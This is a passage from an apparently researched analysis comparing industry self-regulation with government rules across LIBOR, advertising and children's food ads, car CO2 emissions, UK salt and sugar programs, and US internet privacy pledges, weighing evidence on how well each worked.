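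During the crisis banks had another reason to lie. The association published each bank's submission, and a high rate suggested that other banks were afraid to lend to the bank that submitted it. Managers at Barclays told staff to submit lower rates to make the bank look healthier. *The Wall Street Journal* questioned the figures in the spring of 2008. The association reviewed the system that year but still based it on the banks' unsupported estimates. As in the Nasdaq scandal, outsiders publicized the problem and the industry's own body did little to fix it.

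Government agencies imposed the penalties. In June 2012 Barclays agreed to pay £59.5 million to Britain's Financial Services Authority and $360 million to the CFTC and the US Justice Department. UBS paid about $1.5 billion that December, and Deutsche Bank paid $2.5 billion in 2015. Fines across all the banks totaled roughly $9 billion. Cases against individuals have been less successful. Tom Hayes, a former UBS trader, was sentenced to 14 years in prison in 2015, later reduced to 11. The UK Supreme Court quashed his conviction in July 2025 because the trial judge had misdirected the jury.

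After the Barclays settlement, the British government asked Martin Wheatley, a senior official at the Financial Services Authority, to review LIBOR. In September 2012 he recommended that the British Bankers' Association stop running LIBOR, that running it and submitting rates to it become regulated activities, and that manipulating it become a specific crime. He also recommended that banks base their submissions on real transactions wherever possible. The government accepted his recommendations. Statutory regulation began in April 2013, and a new administrator took over in early 2014.

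Regulation could not make up for the lack of transactions. Banks had largely stopped making each other unsecured loans that lasted months, so even an honest submission was often little more than an informed guess. In 2017 the British regulator announced that it would stop persuading banks to submit rates after 2021. The last panel, for US dollars, closed in June 2023, and most new contracts now use rates calculated from actual overnight loans.

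## Advertising: complaints bodies and the pledge on food ads to children

The banks that set LIBOR answered to a trade association with no public agency behind it. Advertisers in the United States and Britain also police themselves, but a company that defies their complaints bodies may have to deal with the government. The American advertising industry has made two promises worth comparing: that ads will be truthful, and that food companies will advertise healthier products to children.

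### How rivals police American ads

The National Advertising Division (NAD) checks whether national advertising in the United States is truthful. The advertising industry founded it in 1971 in response to calls for government regulation, according to BBB National Programs, the nonprofit that now runs it. The government gave up no powers, and the FTC can still act against any false ad for deception.

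Any company, consumer or nonprofit can challenge an ad. Companies pay a filing fee that depends on their revenue. The challenger explains why the ad is misleading, and the advertiser has to show evidence for its claims. NAD's lawyers decide simple cases within 20 business days and take longer over complicated ones. They can recommend that the advertiser change or drop a claim, but they cannot fine anyone or award damages. The loser can appeal to a separate review board, which heard eight appeals in 2025 and sided with NAD in all of them.

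BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 143 closed cases. Competitors brought 106 of them, NAD opened 34 itself, public interest groups brought three, and consumers brought none. Competitors complain because a rival's false claim can take their customers. They also know the product well enough to spot a weak test, and a challenge costs much less than a lawsuit. AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile challenge each other's ads so often that telecommunications is one of NAD's busiest categories.

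Most of the industries described so far had trouble getting members to report each other. Chemical companies gained little by exposing a competitor, and Nasdaq dealers punished colleagues who competed too hard. In advertising, however, a company that reports a competitor's breach may win back sales. This works less well when every company in a market makes the same exaggerated claim, since none wants to draw attention to it. NAD partly makes up for this by monitoring ads itself. In 2025 it found that a study Microsoft had cited for its Copilot assistant showed that users felt more productive but did not prove that they were.

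Advertisers usually lose the cases that the National Advertising Division decides on the claims themselves. It decided 92 such cases from 2025 and found that the advertiser had fully supported its claims in only six.

If a company refuses to take part or to follow a recommendation, NAD announces this in a press release and refers the case to the FTC, which gives such referrals priority. NAD referred 12 cases in 2025, about 8 percent of those closed. The FTC seldom sues after a referral, but BBB National Programs says companies often return to NAD or change their ads once the agency is involved. According to GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, the FTC's head of consumer protection said in 2025 that the agency would keep accepting referrals.

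The other 92 percent did not necessarily comply. Some of those cases closed for administrative reasons, and NAD often relies on the original challenger to notice when an advertiser breaks its promise. NAD also compiles these figures itself.

### Britain's Advertising Standards Authority

The British advertising industry set up the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) in 1961 to write an advertising code, and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) to enforce it. Most ads are still self-regulated, but television and radio ads are co-regulated because the ASA acts on behalf of Ofcom, the public regulator of broadcasting.

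Advertisers pay for the ASA through a levy of 0.1 percent on the cost of advertising space. The industry introduced the levy in the 1970s after a government minister threatened legislation. A separate board collects the money, so the ASA does not know who has paid.

Complaining is free, and nearly all complaints come from the public. ASA staff dismiss those that raise no issue under the code and settle many others informally when the advertiser agrees to make changes. In a formal investigation, the advertiser submits its evidence, and a council made up mostly of people from outside the industry decides the case. The ASA then publishes the ruling and names the advertiser.

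Like NAD, the ASA cannot fine anyone. It can ask publishers and online platforms to refuse an ad, and it can list persistent offenders on its website. As a last resort, it can refer those offenders to Trading Standards, the local consumer protection service, which can prosecute. Ofcom can punish broadcasters.

ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025* says that the ASA resolved more than 40,000 complaints about 25,397 ads, and that its work led companies to amend or withdraw 22,383 ads. Their *Mid-year report 2025* says that the ASA enforced 97 percent of its formal investigations in the first half of the year, up from 92 percent a year earlier. These figures are also self-reported.

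The 97 percent figure measures whether advertisers obey once the ASA has caught them. To find out how many break the rules, the ASA has to sample ads that nobody complained about. When it did this with nearly 6,000 online alcohol ads, 96 percent appeared to comply. But in 2025 only 57 percent of ads by social media influencers were properly labeled, up from 35 percent in 2021. Another 34 percent had no label at all. An unlabeled ad looks like an ordinary post, so few people know to complain.

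### How the threat of a law on children's ads disappeared

In 1978 the FTC proposed strict limits on television advertising to children. Its staff suggested banning all ads aimed at children too young to understand that ads are meant to sell them something. For older children, they suggested banning ads for the sugary foods that did the most harm to teeth and making companies pay for health messages to balance their ads for other sugary foods.

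Food companies, broadcasters and toy makers campaigned against the plan, and *The Washington Post* accused the agency of trying to become a "national nanny." Congress briefly let the FTC's funding lapse in 1980. It also passed a law that barred the agency from using unfairness as the basis for these or similar rules on advertising to children. The FTC could still act against deceptive ads, but that power didn't cover truthful ads for sugary cereal.

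The agency ended the proceeding in 1981. Its staff still thought young children could not understand advertising but saw no practical way to protect them. Young children watched many programs alongside older viewers, so a ban limited to programs with a mostly young audience would have covered very little.

The 1980 law is still in force, and like the derivatives law of 2000, it made the threat of new rules much weaker.

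Rising childhood obesity revived the issue. In 2006 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, urged food companies to shift their advertising toward healthier products and said Congress should legislate if voluntary efforts failed. Late that year the Council of Better Business Bureaus, which then also ran NAD, launched the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative (CFBAI) with 10 large companies. Members pledged to advertise only healthier products to children under 12, or not to advertise to them at all. According to Healthy Eating Research (2021), a research program on childhood nutrition, each company at first wrote its own definition of "healthier."

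In April 2011 the FTC and three other federal agencies proposed nutrition guidelines for food marketed to children. The guidelines were voluntary, but the industry lobbied hard against them. That July the CFBAI announced a common set of nutrition standards for its members, to take effect at the end of 2013. In December Congress told the agencies to analyze the costs and benefits of their guidelines before finishing them, and the agencies dropped the project.

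The industry's standards were weaker than the federal proposal. They let companies advertise a cereal with 10 grams of sugar per serving. The federal proposal capped added sugar at 13 grams, but for foods with small servings it applied the cap to 50 grams of food. A cereal with 10 grams of added sugar in a 30-gram serving has almost 17 grams per 50 grams, so it would have exceeded the federal cap despite meeting the industry's standard.

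### Complete compliance and the same kinds of food

Kunkel, Castonguay and Filer (2015), in *Evaluating Industry Self-Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*, compared 625 food ads from children's programs in 2007, before the pledge, with 354 from 2013, after it. The ads aired during the same ten weeks of each year on seven television channels, including Nickelodeon and Cartoon Network. The researchers sorted the products with a government system that labels foods "Go" (fine to eat almost anytime), "Slow" (a few times a week) or "Whoa" (only once in a while).

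All 247 ads that members ran in the 2013 sample met the advertiser's own nutrition standard. Yet 75.3 percent were for "Whoa" products and none were for "Go" products, according to the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Most Foods and Beverages Advertised to Children Fall Short of Federal Standards* (2015). In 2007, 76.4 percent of the same companies' ads were for "Whoa" products. The foundation paid for the study.

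The companies could keep their promise so easily because they had defined it themselves. An NPR article carried by WGBH (2015) reports that Kellogg's standard allowed up to 12 grams of added sugar per serving, which is 40 percent of the weight of a 30-gram serving of cereal. Members had also promised to use characters from films and television only to promote healthier foods, but 61 percent of the ads with such characters were for "Whoa" products.

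Companies outside the program did worse. They ran 30 percent of the food ads in 2013, and 92.5 percent of those were for "Whoa" products. The pledge may have restrained its members, or companies with more sugary products may have stayed out. The second explanation looks more likely for those years, because the members' record hardly changed between 2007 and 2013.

The CFBAI checks its members' compliance itself and has consistently reported that compliance is nearly perfect, and independent researchers agree. The CFBAI's director, Elaine Kolish, told NPR that the government's food labels were flawed and that progress had been "substantial." She said that some cereals advertised to children had once contained 15 grams of sugar per serving and that the limit was now 10.

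Her reply is partly convincing. A cereal with a third less sugar is a better product, but Kunkel and colleagues' method shows no improvement if the cereal is still a "Whoa" food. They also collected their data before the common standards took effect. Still, after a promise to advertise healthier food, the public had reason to expect more than somewhat less sugary versions of the same cereals.

### What happened after the standards became stricter

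Powell, Leider and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in Children's Exposure to Food and Beverage Advertising on Television*, used audience data from about 41,000 American households to track the food and drink ads children saw from 2013 to 2022. They counted a product as unhealthy if it exceeded the limits on saturated fat, trans fat, sugar or sodium that the federal agencies had proposed in 2011. The table shows their results for children aged 6 to 11.

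| | 2013 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Food and restaurant ads seen per child per year | 4,860 | 1,046 |
| Members' ads seen, all programs | 2,868 | 462 |
| Members' ads seen, children's programs | 1,293 | 27 |
| Unhealthy share of members' food and drink ads, children's programs | 94.6% | 51.0% |
| Unhealthy share of non-members' food and drink ads, children's programs | 89.8% | 79.3% |

On children's programs, members improved far more than non-members. This is the best evidence that the pledge had an effect, though the improvement came only after the CFBAI replaced the companies' own standards with common ones and tightened them again in 2020. But a new federal rule requiring food labels to list added sugar took effect at about the same time, and Jensen, Fleming-Milici and Harris (2023) point out in *Are U.S. food and beverage companies now advertising healthy products to children* that the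 rule may explain some of the drop in sugar.

By 2022, however, the pledge applied to very few of the ads that children saw. It covers a program only if children's share of the audience meets a threshold, which was typically 35 percent and is now 30. If two million children and eight million adults watch a talent show, children are 20 percent of the audience and the pledge does not apply. It does apply to a cartoon that 100,000 children watch with 100,000 adults, although the talent show reaches 20 times as many children. Children's programs accounted for 45 percent of the members' ads that a child aged 6 to 11 saw in 2013, but only 6 percent in 2022.

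The total number of ads also fell sharply, but the pledge probably contributed little to the decline. Children were watching much less traditional television, and companies outside the program cut back as well. Earlier, the UConn Rudd Center's *FACTS 2017 Conclusions* (2020) had credited members with significant progress because children saw half as many of their ads on children's television in 2016 as in 2007. But between 2013 and 2016, the number of food ads children saw on all television fell by 13 percent while their viewing fell by 15 to 20 percent, so they saw slightly more food ads per hour. Many of the ads have since moved online, where researchers have less data.

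Jensen and colleagues found that companies could also comply without changing much because of how the CFBAI's list of products that members may advertise to children works in practice. In 2021, 99.8 percent of members' ads that children saw on children's channels were for brands on the list. But yogurts made up 53 percent of the listed foods and 2 percent of the food ads, while cereals made up 13 percent of the foods and 62 percent of the ads. On a nutrition scale from 0 to 100, the typical listed food scored 47 if companies advertised it on these channels and 72 if they did not. British regulators use the same scale and do not allow foods that score 62 or less to be advertised to children.

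### Britain turns to a law

British rules had long kept ads for unhealthy food away from programs and websites with a large share of children in the audience. This left the same gap as the American pledge. In 2018 the government proposed to close it by law, and Parliament passed the act in 2022. The restrictions were to start in January 2023 but did not take effect until January 5, 2026. The British research foundation Nesta counts eight consultations and four delays in *Mind the gaps*, and attributes some of the delay to industry lobbying.

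Television channels and on-demand services may no longer show ads for identifiable "less healthy" products between 5:30 a.m. and 9 p.m., and companies may not pay to advertise those products online at any hour. The law therefore covers general-audience programs, such as talent shows, as well as children's cartoons. Powell and colleagues recommend that the United States also set limits by time of day.

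The law also has large gaps. It covers only 13 categories of food and drink, and it leaves out billboards, companies' own websites and firms with fewer than 250 employees. Companies may also advertise a brand as long as they show no identifiable unhealthy product. In early 2025 lawyers advised that the act did not clearly allow this, and CAP proposed a cautious interpretation. Under industry pressure, the government postponed the start again and wrote the exemption for brand advertising into law.

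During that last delay, the industry promised to follow the restrictions voluntarily from October 1, 2025. A House of Lords committee considered the promise unenforceable, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). In a letter to Parliament on the day the law took effect, the public health minister, Dalton (2026), reported "a positive shift in the type of adverts shown" since October but gave no figures.

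The ASA now enforces the law from day to day, and Ofcom can step in with statutory penalties. The early evidence is mostly about enforcement. In July 2026 the ASA published its decisions in six cases and banned ads by Mars and the fried chicken chain Morley's (West, 2026, *ASA bans ads by Mars and Morley’s under new HFSS rules*). In November it banned ads by two chocolate makers (Bhowmik, 2026, *Lindt, Tony’s Chocolonely fall foul of UK ad rules*). In December it ruled against Mars again, over an Instagram ad for KIND snacks, after a complaint from the Obesity Health Alliance, a campaign group (Business Quarter, 2026, *ASA ruling exposes interactive advertising risks*). These rulings show that large companies are breaking the new rules and that the ASA is acting on complaints, but they don't show whether children see fewer ads for unhealthy food.

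There are only forecasts of the restrictions' effects. The government expects them to remove up to 7.2 billion calories a year from British children's diets. That is about 500 calories a year for each of roughly 14 million children, or less than two a day. Nesta estimates that the restrictions affect 8 percent of spending on food and drink advertising, and that this could fall to 1 percent as companies move their money to billboards and brand ads. Its figures include advertising aimed at adults, so the law could remove a larger share of children's exposure.

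## Car emissions, salt and sugar: pledges compared with the rules before and after them

Britain's limits on food advertising are less than a year old, so it is too early to compare them with the pledges they replaced. The records for cars, salt and sugar are longer. European carmakers worked under a pledge for a decade and then under a law. British food companies had a closely supervised voluntary salt program and then a looser one. From 2016, the British government asked companies to take sugar out of food while preparing to tax sugary soft drinks.

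### The carmakers' promise of 1998

In the mid-1990s European governments wanted the average new car to emit no more than 120 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer, ideally by 2005 and no later than 2010. The European Automobile Manufacturers Association (ACEA) promised less in 1998, an average of 140 grams by 2008, which was about a quarter below the 1995 level of 185. Japanese and Korean carmakers promised the same for 2009. The European Commission accepted these pledges in place of a law. According to the Council of the European Union, the strategy also relied on taxes that favored efficient cars and on better information for buyers.

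The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999) set out the terms. ACEA would aim for 165 to 170 grams by 2003, and the two sides would monitor progress together. If ACEA missed the 2008 target or fell too far behind before then, the Commission intended to propose a law, unless the carmakers could not be held responsible for the failure.

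This pledge was much more specific than the chemical industry's promise of "ongoing reduction," but it applied to the association's members collectively, which left room for free riding. The World Resources Institute's *Transparency Issues with ACEA Agreement* objected that the public could not see how the companies would divide the costs.

The average emissions in the table are in grams per kilometer and come from the European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010).

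| Year | ACEA members | All new cars |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 170.4 | 172.2 |
| 2001 | 168.2 | 169.7 |
| 2002 | 165.6 | 167.2 |
| 2003 | 163.7 | 165.5 |
| 2004 | 161.8 | 163.4 |
| 2005 | 161.1 | 162.4 |
| 2006 | 160.8 | 161.3 |
| 2007 | 158.1 | 158.7 |
| 2008 | 153.3 | 153.5 |

ACEA's members reached the CO2 range set for 2003 two years early, but the association soon warned that further cuts would be harder and could be costly, according to Just Auto's *CO2 emissions from new cars falling in Europe*. Between 2003 and 2006, their average emissions fell by less than a gram a year. The Commission had set no other checkpoint before 2008, and the campaign group Transport & Environment complained in its briefing, *EU Climate Policy for Passenger Cars*, that official monitoring was regularly late.

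By 2008 ACEA's members had cut emissions by roughly 32 of the 45 grams they had promised, which left them about 13 grams above their target. An official correction for a change in the test would reduce the shortfall by about one gram.

Some of the early progress came from a switch to diesel, which rose from 31 percent of new cars in 2000 to 48 percent in 2004. If the emissions of petrol and diesel cars had stayed at their 2000 levels, the switch would have lowered the average by about 3 grams, a third of the actual fall. Cars were also getting heavier and more powerful, which offset some of the gains from better engines.

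### What changed when the pledge became a law

The Commission proposed a law in December 2007, and the European Union adopted it in April 2009. The law set an average of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015. Each manufacturer now had its own limit, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and had to pay for exceeding it. The charge was small for the first few grams and then rose to €95 per car for each further gram. Under the original scale, a company that sold a million cars averaging 10 grams over its limit would have owed about €710 million.

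Official emissions then fell much faster. The average for all new cars had dropped by just under 2 grams a year between 2000 and 2007. According to the European Environment Agency, it dropped by almost 5 grams a year between 2008 and 2015, to about 119.5 grams. The average fell below 130 grams in 2013, two years before that limit applied in full.

The law was only one reason emissions fell. The largest yearly drop the Commission had yet recorded, 5.2 grams, came in 2008, before the law existed. Carmakers knew by then that it was coming, but buyers were also facing expensive fuel and the start of a recession. National taxes mattered too. In France, which that year began paying buyers of cleaner cars and charging buyers of dirtier ones, the average fell by more than 9 grams.

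More seriously, many of the later reductions appeared only in laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared official figures with drivers' actual fuel use and found that real emissions were about 9 percent above the official figure for cars sold in 2001 and about 42 percent above it for those sold in 2016. Applied to the official averages, those gaps imply that real emissions fell from about 185 grams to 168, a third of the official improvement.

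The test procedure was old and permissive. Manufacturers could prepare the test car with hard tires and little optional equipment, and run the test in favorable temperatures. Much of this was legal. The pledge had relied on the same test. The gap between test results and emissions on the road had begun to grow before 2009, but most of the increase came under the law. Fines gave carmakers a stronger reason both to cut emissions and to exploit the test.

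The European Union began phasing in a more realistic test in 2017 and later required new cars to record their own fuel consumption. In 2024 the Commission reported that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 still emitted about 20 percent more on the road than in the new test. The law therefore probably sped up progress, but by much less than the official figures suggest.

### Two voluntary salt programs

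Too much salt raises blood pressure, and in rich countries most dietary salt comes from processed food. In 2003 Britain's Food Standards Agency set out to cut average intake from 9.5 grams a day to 6 by 2010. In 2006 it published targets for 85 types of food. No law required companies to meet them, but ministers repeatedly threatened to legislate if companies did not cooperate. The agency also tracked the salt in individual products and measured people's intake through national urine surveys.

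Salt levels fell by 57 percent in breakfast cereals and 25 percent in sweet biscuits between 2004 and 2011, according to *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”*. Hashem, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Outcomes of sugar reduction policies*, credit the program with reducing average intake by 1.4 grams a day. That reduction was well short of the goal but large for a voluntary program.

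In 2011 a new government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal, in which companies chose from a list of pledges on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work. *Comparative institutional analysis for public health* quotes the health secretary, Andrew Lansley, as saying it would "secure more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation." The government had no salt law to repeal, but it gave up most of the pressure that had made the earlier targets matter. The Deal kept the agency's salt targets for 2012 but gave the industry more freedom to set and monitor later ones. *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, an analysis of why the program had so little effect, counts 16 industry representatives among the 21 members of the Deal's main group in 2013.

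Laverty and colleagues (2019) tried to measure how the change affected salt intake. They used national surveys in which adults collected their urine for 24 hours, the most reliable way to measure how much salt a population eats. Men's daily intake fell by 0.20 grams a year between 2003 and 2010, but by only 0.11 grams a year after the Deal began. For women the decline slowed from 0.12 grams a year to 0.07.

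The researchers then simulated the English population twice, once with the slower decline and once as if the earlier trend had continued. The difference came to about 9,900 extra cases of heart disease and stroke and 1,500 of stomach cancer between 2011 and 2018. They projected another 26,000 cases of heart disease and stroke and 3,800 of stomach cancer by 2025 if nothing changed.

The slowdown is better established than the disease figures, though only two surveys, in 2011 and 2014, were done after the Deal began. The disease figures come from a simulation in which salt intake would otherwise have kept falling at a constant rate, but the easiest cuts probably came first. When the simulation used a decline that flattened out over time instead, the estimate of extra heart disease and stroke cases up to 2018 fell from 9,900 to 6,100.

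In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at salt intake*, Alun Hughes of University College London thought the straight-line assumption plausible but impossible to verify. Tom Sanders of King's College London found the estimated health effects surprisingly large for such a small change in diet, and doubted the link with stomach cancer.

### Pledging to do what was already under way

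In *Has a public–private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England?*, Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015) examined the plans that companies and other organizations submitted for the Deal's food pledges. Pairs of researchers read each plan independently and judged whether the Deal had prompted the actions in it. A statement like "We have been reducing calories in our products for years" would count as something already happening, while a new promise to add 10 percent more vegetables by a certain date would count as a result of the Deal.

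The researchers judged that the Deal had probably prompted 26 percent of 312 planned actions and might have prompted another 37 percent. The remaining 37 percent had already happened or were under way when the Deal started. The researchers relied on what companies wrote, and a company might have described its plans badly. But they took the plans at face value, which probably made the Deal look more effective than it was.

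Nearly half of the organizations that signed the salt pledge planned to change their recipes, but the researchers did not credit the Deal with any of those plans. The most likely explanation is that companies were still carrying out work they had begun under the Food Standards Agency. Counting signatures and recipe changes would therefore overstate the Deal's effect.

It was also hard to tell whether companies kept their pledges. Many progress reports were missing or vague, and the Department of Health told the researchers that its website had overwritten some 2013 reports when companies filed new ones.

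### A target for food and a tax on drinks

In 2016 the government asked companies to help reduce the sugar in children's diets by cutting it by 20 percent by 2020 in ten types of food, including cereals, biscuits and chocolate. It also announced a levy on soft drinks, to begin in April 2018.

The food program was better designed than the Responsibility Deal. A public agency set the target, published guidelines for each type of food, and reported each company's results. Ministers said they would consider other measures if progress was too slow.

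The results were still poor. *Sugar reduction* (2022), the final official report, found that the average sugar content of food sold in shops had fallen by 3.5 percent. It fell by 14.9 percent in cereals and 13.5 percent in yogurts, but by only 3.1 percent in biscuits and 0.9 percent in chocolate. No type of food reached 20 percent. In restaurants, takeaways and similar outlets, the average fell by 0.2 percent from 2017.

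The average sugar content of drinks subject to the levy fell by 46 percent between 2015 and 2020. Hashem and colleagues compare the 3.5 percent fall for food with a 34.3 percent fall for drinks, but the drinks figure measures the total amount of sugar sold. On that measure, sugar from the foods in the program rose by 7.1 percent, partly because people ate at home more in the first months of the pandemic.

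The drinks companies sold 21 percent more of the drinks covered by the levy in 2020 than in 2015, because sales of low-sugar drinks grew so much.

### Why the levy changed recipes

The British levy on sugary drinks rises in steps with sugar content, which gives a company a reason to remove only some of the sugar. A tax of the same amount on every sugary drink would give it little reason to do so. At the levy's original rates, a manufacturer paid 24 pence a liter on a drink with at least 8 grams of sugar per 100 milliliters, 18 pence on one with 5 to 8 grams, and nothing below 5 grams.

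A company whose lemonade contains 9 grams of sugar per 100 ml would save 6 pence a liter in tax by cutting the sugar to 7 grams, and the full 24 pence by cutting it to 4.9. It could therefore avoid the tax without making the drink sugar-free, and companies had two years between the announcement and the start of the tax to change their recipes.

*Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025), the government's response to a consultation, says that about 65 percent of the drinks above the 5-gram threshold in 2015 had moved below it by 2019. As a result, the levy raised £240 million in its first year, less than half of the £520 million originally forecast.

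*Supply- and demand-side drivers of the change in the sugar density* (Gressier, Frost and colleagues, 2025) used the purchases of about 30,000 households to separate changes in products from changes in shopping. The sugar content of the soft drinks people bought fell by 41 percent between 2015 and 2019. New recipes accounted for 19 percentage points of this, products entering or leaving the market for 14, and shoppers switching between existing drinks for 8. In the food program, sugar content fell by 2 percent by the paper's measure, nearly all of it because companies changed their products.

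Their method shows how sugar content fell but not whether the levy caused it. Some drinks companies had already made voluntary commitments to use less sugar. However, *Reductions in sugar sales from soft drinks in the UK* (2020) found that the decline accelerated between 2017 and 2018, as the levy took effect. *The impact of the UK soft drink industry levy* found that the share of eligible drinks below the levy's sugar threshold jumped by 8 percentage points at one large supermarket in April 2018. Both results suggest that the levy led companies to cut sugar more than they already were.

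The levy also protected companies from being undercut by competitors that kept the sugar in. Under the food program, a company that cut the sugar in a popular biscuit risked losing customers to a rival that did not. Hashem and colleagues add that some companies sold a version with 30 percent less sugar beside the original. These companies then had a reason not to cut the sugar in the original, because the new product would lose its "30 percent less" label if they did.

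But drinks are easier to change than most food. A manufacturer can replace the sugar in lemonade with water and a sweetener, while sugar gives a biscuit much of its bulk and texture. The gap between 46 percent and 3.5 percent therefore can't all be due to using a tax rather than a pledge. The comparison also doesn't show that a similar tax on biscuits would have cut their sugar by close to half.

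### What a credible threat added

The levy originally exempted milk drinks. The government instead set a voluntary target of a 20 percent cut in sugar by 2021 and said it would review the exemption in 2020. By then, makers of packaged milk drinks had cut sugar by 29.7 percent. This supports the view that drinks are easier to reformulate and shows that companies can beat a voluntary target when they have reason to expect a tax if they miss it.

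Milkshakes made in cafés also had a voluntary target, but the levy applies only to packaged drinks. The average sugar content of café milkshakes rose by 12.7 percent. The café figures are less reliable because rarely sold milkshakes count as much as popular ones, but the contrast is still large.

These voluntary programs had very different results, so it makes little sense to ask whether pledges work in general. Published targets seem to help, but the sugar program for food had published targets and detailed public reporting and still achieved less than a fifth of its goal. The Food Standards Agency's salt program and the target for packaged milk drinks did better, and in both cases companies had reason to believe the government would act if they didn't. Carmakers also faced a threat of government action, but it was years away for most of the pledge and aimed at the whole industry, so no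 single company had to fear the consequences of its own failure.

In January 2028, the British government will extend the levy to milk drinks with added sugar and lower the sugar threshold for all drinks from 5 grams to 4.5. HMRC published draft legislation in July in *Changes to the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2026). The share of soft drinks subject to the tax will rise from 13 to 25 percent unless companies change their recipes, according to the IFS's *Assessing recent changes to the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2026).

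Food companies face less pressure. The government says that using taxes to change recipes across the food industry would pose significant practical difficulties, and it plans to require large companies to report how much healthy food they sell. Bandy, Amies-Cull and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating the Potential Impact of the 2024 UK Salt Reduction Targets* that Britain's salt program now has 108 targets, all still voluntary.

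## Internet privacy in the United States

American web companies faced the threat of a privacy law for only about three years. In the late 1990s the Federal Trade Commission let them try to show that they could protect people's privacy without legislation. In 2000 it decided that they had not done enough and asked Congress to act, but it dropped the request in 2001 under a new chairman. Makers of packaged milk drinks in Britain also faced a threat when they cut sugar, because the government was openly considering a tax.

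Federal law already protected certain records, such as credit reports, but no general law limited what an online shop or news site could do with the information it collected. Congress left the existing protections in place but held back from writing a general law, and the FTC kept its power to punish companies that broke their own promises.

### What the FTC's surveys found

The FTC judged websites by four principles. Notice means telling people what a site collects and how it uses the information. Choice means letting them refuse further uses, such as marketing. Access means letting them see and correct their records, and security means protecting those records from misuse.

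In March 1998, 40 FTC employees examined more than 1,400 websites. The FTC reported that 92 percent of the 674 commercial sites in the general sample collected personal information. Only 14 percent disclosed anything about how they used it, and about 2 percent had a comprehensive privacy policy. Of 212 children's sites, 89 percent collected personal information from children, and fewer than 10 percent gave parents any control. The FTC asked for a law to protect children, which Congress passed that October, and gave the industry more time to protect everyone else's privacy through self-regulation.

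Mary Culnan, a Georgetown University professor, ran the next survey in 1999, and the FTC surveyed sites again in early 2000. *Privacy Online* (2000) covered 335 randomly chosen sites with at least 39,000 visitors a month, and 91 of the 100 busiest sites. In the table, the 2000 figures on the four principles cover only sites that collected personally identifying information.

| | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
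|---|---|---|---|
| Any privacy statement, general sample | 14% | 66% | 88% |
| Any privacy statement, busiest sites | 71% | 93% | 100% |
| All four principles at least in part, general sample | – | 10% | 20% |
| All four principles at least in part, busiest sites | – | – | 42% |

The rise from 14 to 88 percent in the share of sites with a privacy statement overstates the progress, because the 1998 sample included little-visited sites and the later ones did not. The FTC also counted a site as having a privacy statement even if it said only "This is a secure order form." Staff read what companies said about privacy but did not test whether the companies followed it.

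Even when the FTC counted only notice and choice, just 41 percent of the general sample and 60 percent of the busiest sites met the standard. This count left out access and security, which the industry could argue were hard to define. An advisory committee of 40 people had failed to agree on them.

In May 2000 the FTC voted 3–2 to ask Congress to write all four principles into law. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* called the FTC's report "embarrassingly flawed" and objected to abandoning self-regulation so soon after accepting it. The other dissenter, Thomas Leary, supported some legislation but thought that clear notice would usually be enough. The Clinton administration was also lukewarm. RCR Wireless reported that Commerce Secretary William Daley was still giving companies a chance to solve the problem themselves.

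Timothy Muris became chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in June 2001. That October he said it was "too soon to conclude that we can fashion workable legislation," according to the FTC. Banks had just begun sending customers the privacy notices required by a 1999 law, and Muris wanted to learn from that experience first. He promised to put 50 percent more resources into enforcing existing laws and to create a national Do Not Call list for people who did not want telemarketing calls, CBS News' *A New Approach To Privacy* (2001) reported. The list opened in 2003 and became very popular, so Muris was still expanding some privacy protections. But critics quoted in Government Technology's *FTC Chiefs New Privacy Agenda Attacked* said that refusing to seek a law would penalize companies that already treated people fairly, because their competitors could keep exploiting personal data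 freely.

### Data brokers and advertising networks

The industry created several bodies to show that it could regulate itself. One was the Individual Reference Services Group, whose 14 members sold information for identifying or finding people. They included LexisNexis and the credit bureaus Equifax and Experian. In 1997 the members promised to restrict who could buy non-public information, to supply it only to resellers that followed the same rules, and to undergo annual reviews. The FTC recommended giving the plan a chance, though it noted that people would have no way to check for errors in the public records these companies held about them.

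Gellman and Dixon (2011), in *Many Failures*, a history of these programs, found signs that some members had been reviewed, but the group did not post the reports on its website. The group disbanded in September 2001, saying that the 1999 banking law now regulated the information. Gellman and Dixon call this explanation deceptive, because the law applied to financial institutions and not to companies that locate people.

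The FTC's rules under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act treated credit bureaus as financial institutions and limited their sale of names, addresses and Social Security numbers taken from bank records. The Individual Reference Services Group, an industry group, sued to overturn the rules and lost in April 2001. The rules covered only part of what the group's members had pledged, and the rest of the pledge ended when the group disbanded.

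The Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) dealt with online tracking. An advertising network places ads on thousands of unrelated websites. It stores a cookie, a small file that can contain an identification number, in a visitor's browser and reads it whenever that browser loads one of the network's ads, so it can record what the visitor looks at across those sites.

Online advertising networks announced the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) at a Federal Trade Commission workshop in November 1999 and published their principles the next year with the agency's support. Their main promise was an opt-out. Anyone who didn't want targeted ads could visit a web page and receive a special cookie from each member, which the member would treat as a request to stop. But people who cleared their cookies to protect their privacy also deleted the opt-out. Users had to opt out separately on every browser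 and computer they used, and the opt-out had no effect on networks outside the NAI. Companies could also track people by methods that did not depend on ordinary cookies.

The World Privacy Forum's *The National Advertising Initiative* reconstructed the NAI's membership from archived web pages. The NAI had 12 members in November 2000, five a year later, and two in 2002 and 2003. It had delegated enforcement to TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices and was itself an NAI member for a year. TRUSTe published less and less about complaints against NAI members, and in 2006 it stopped reporting on them separately. The World Privacy Forum found no evidence that the NAI's promised audits had taken place.

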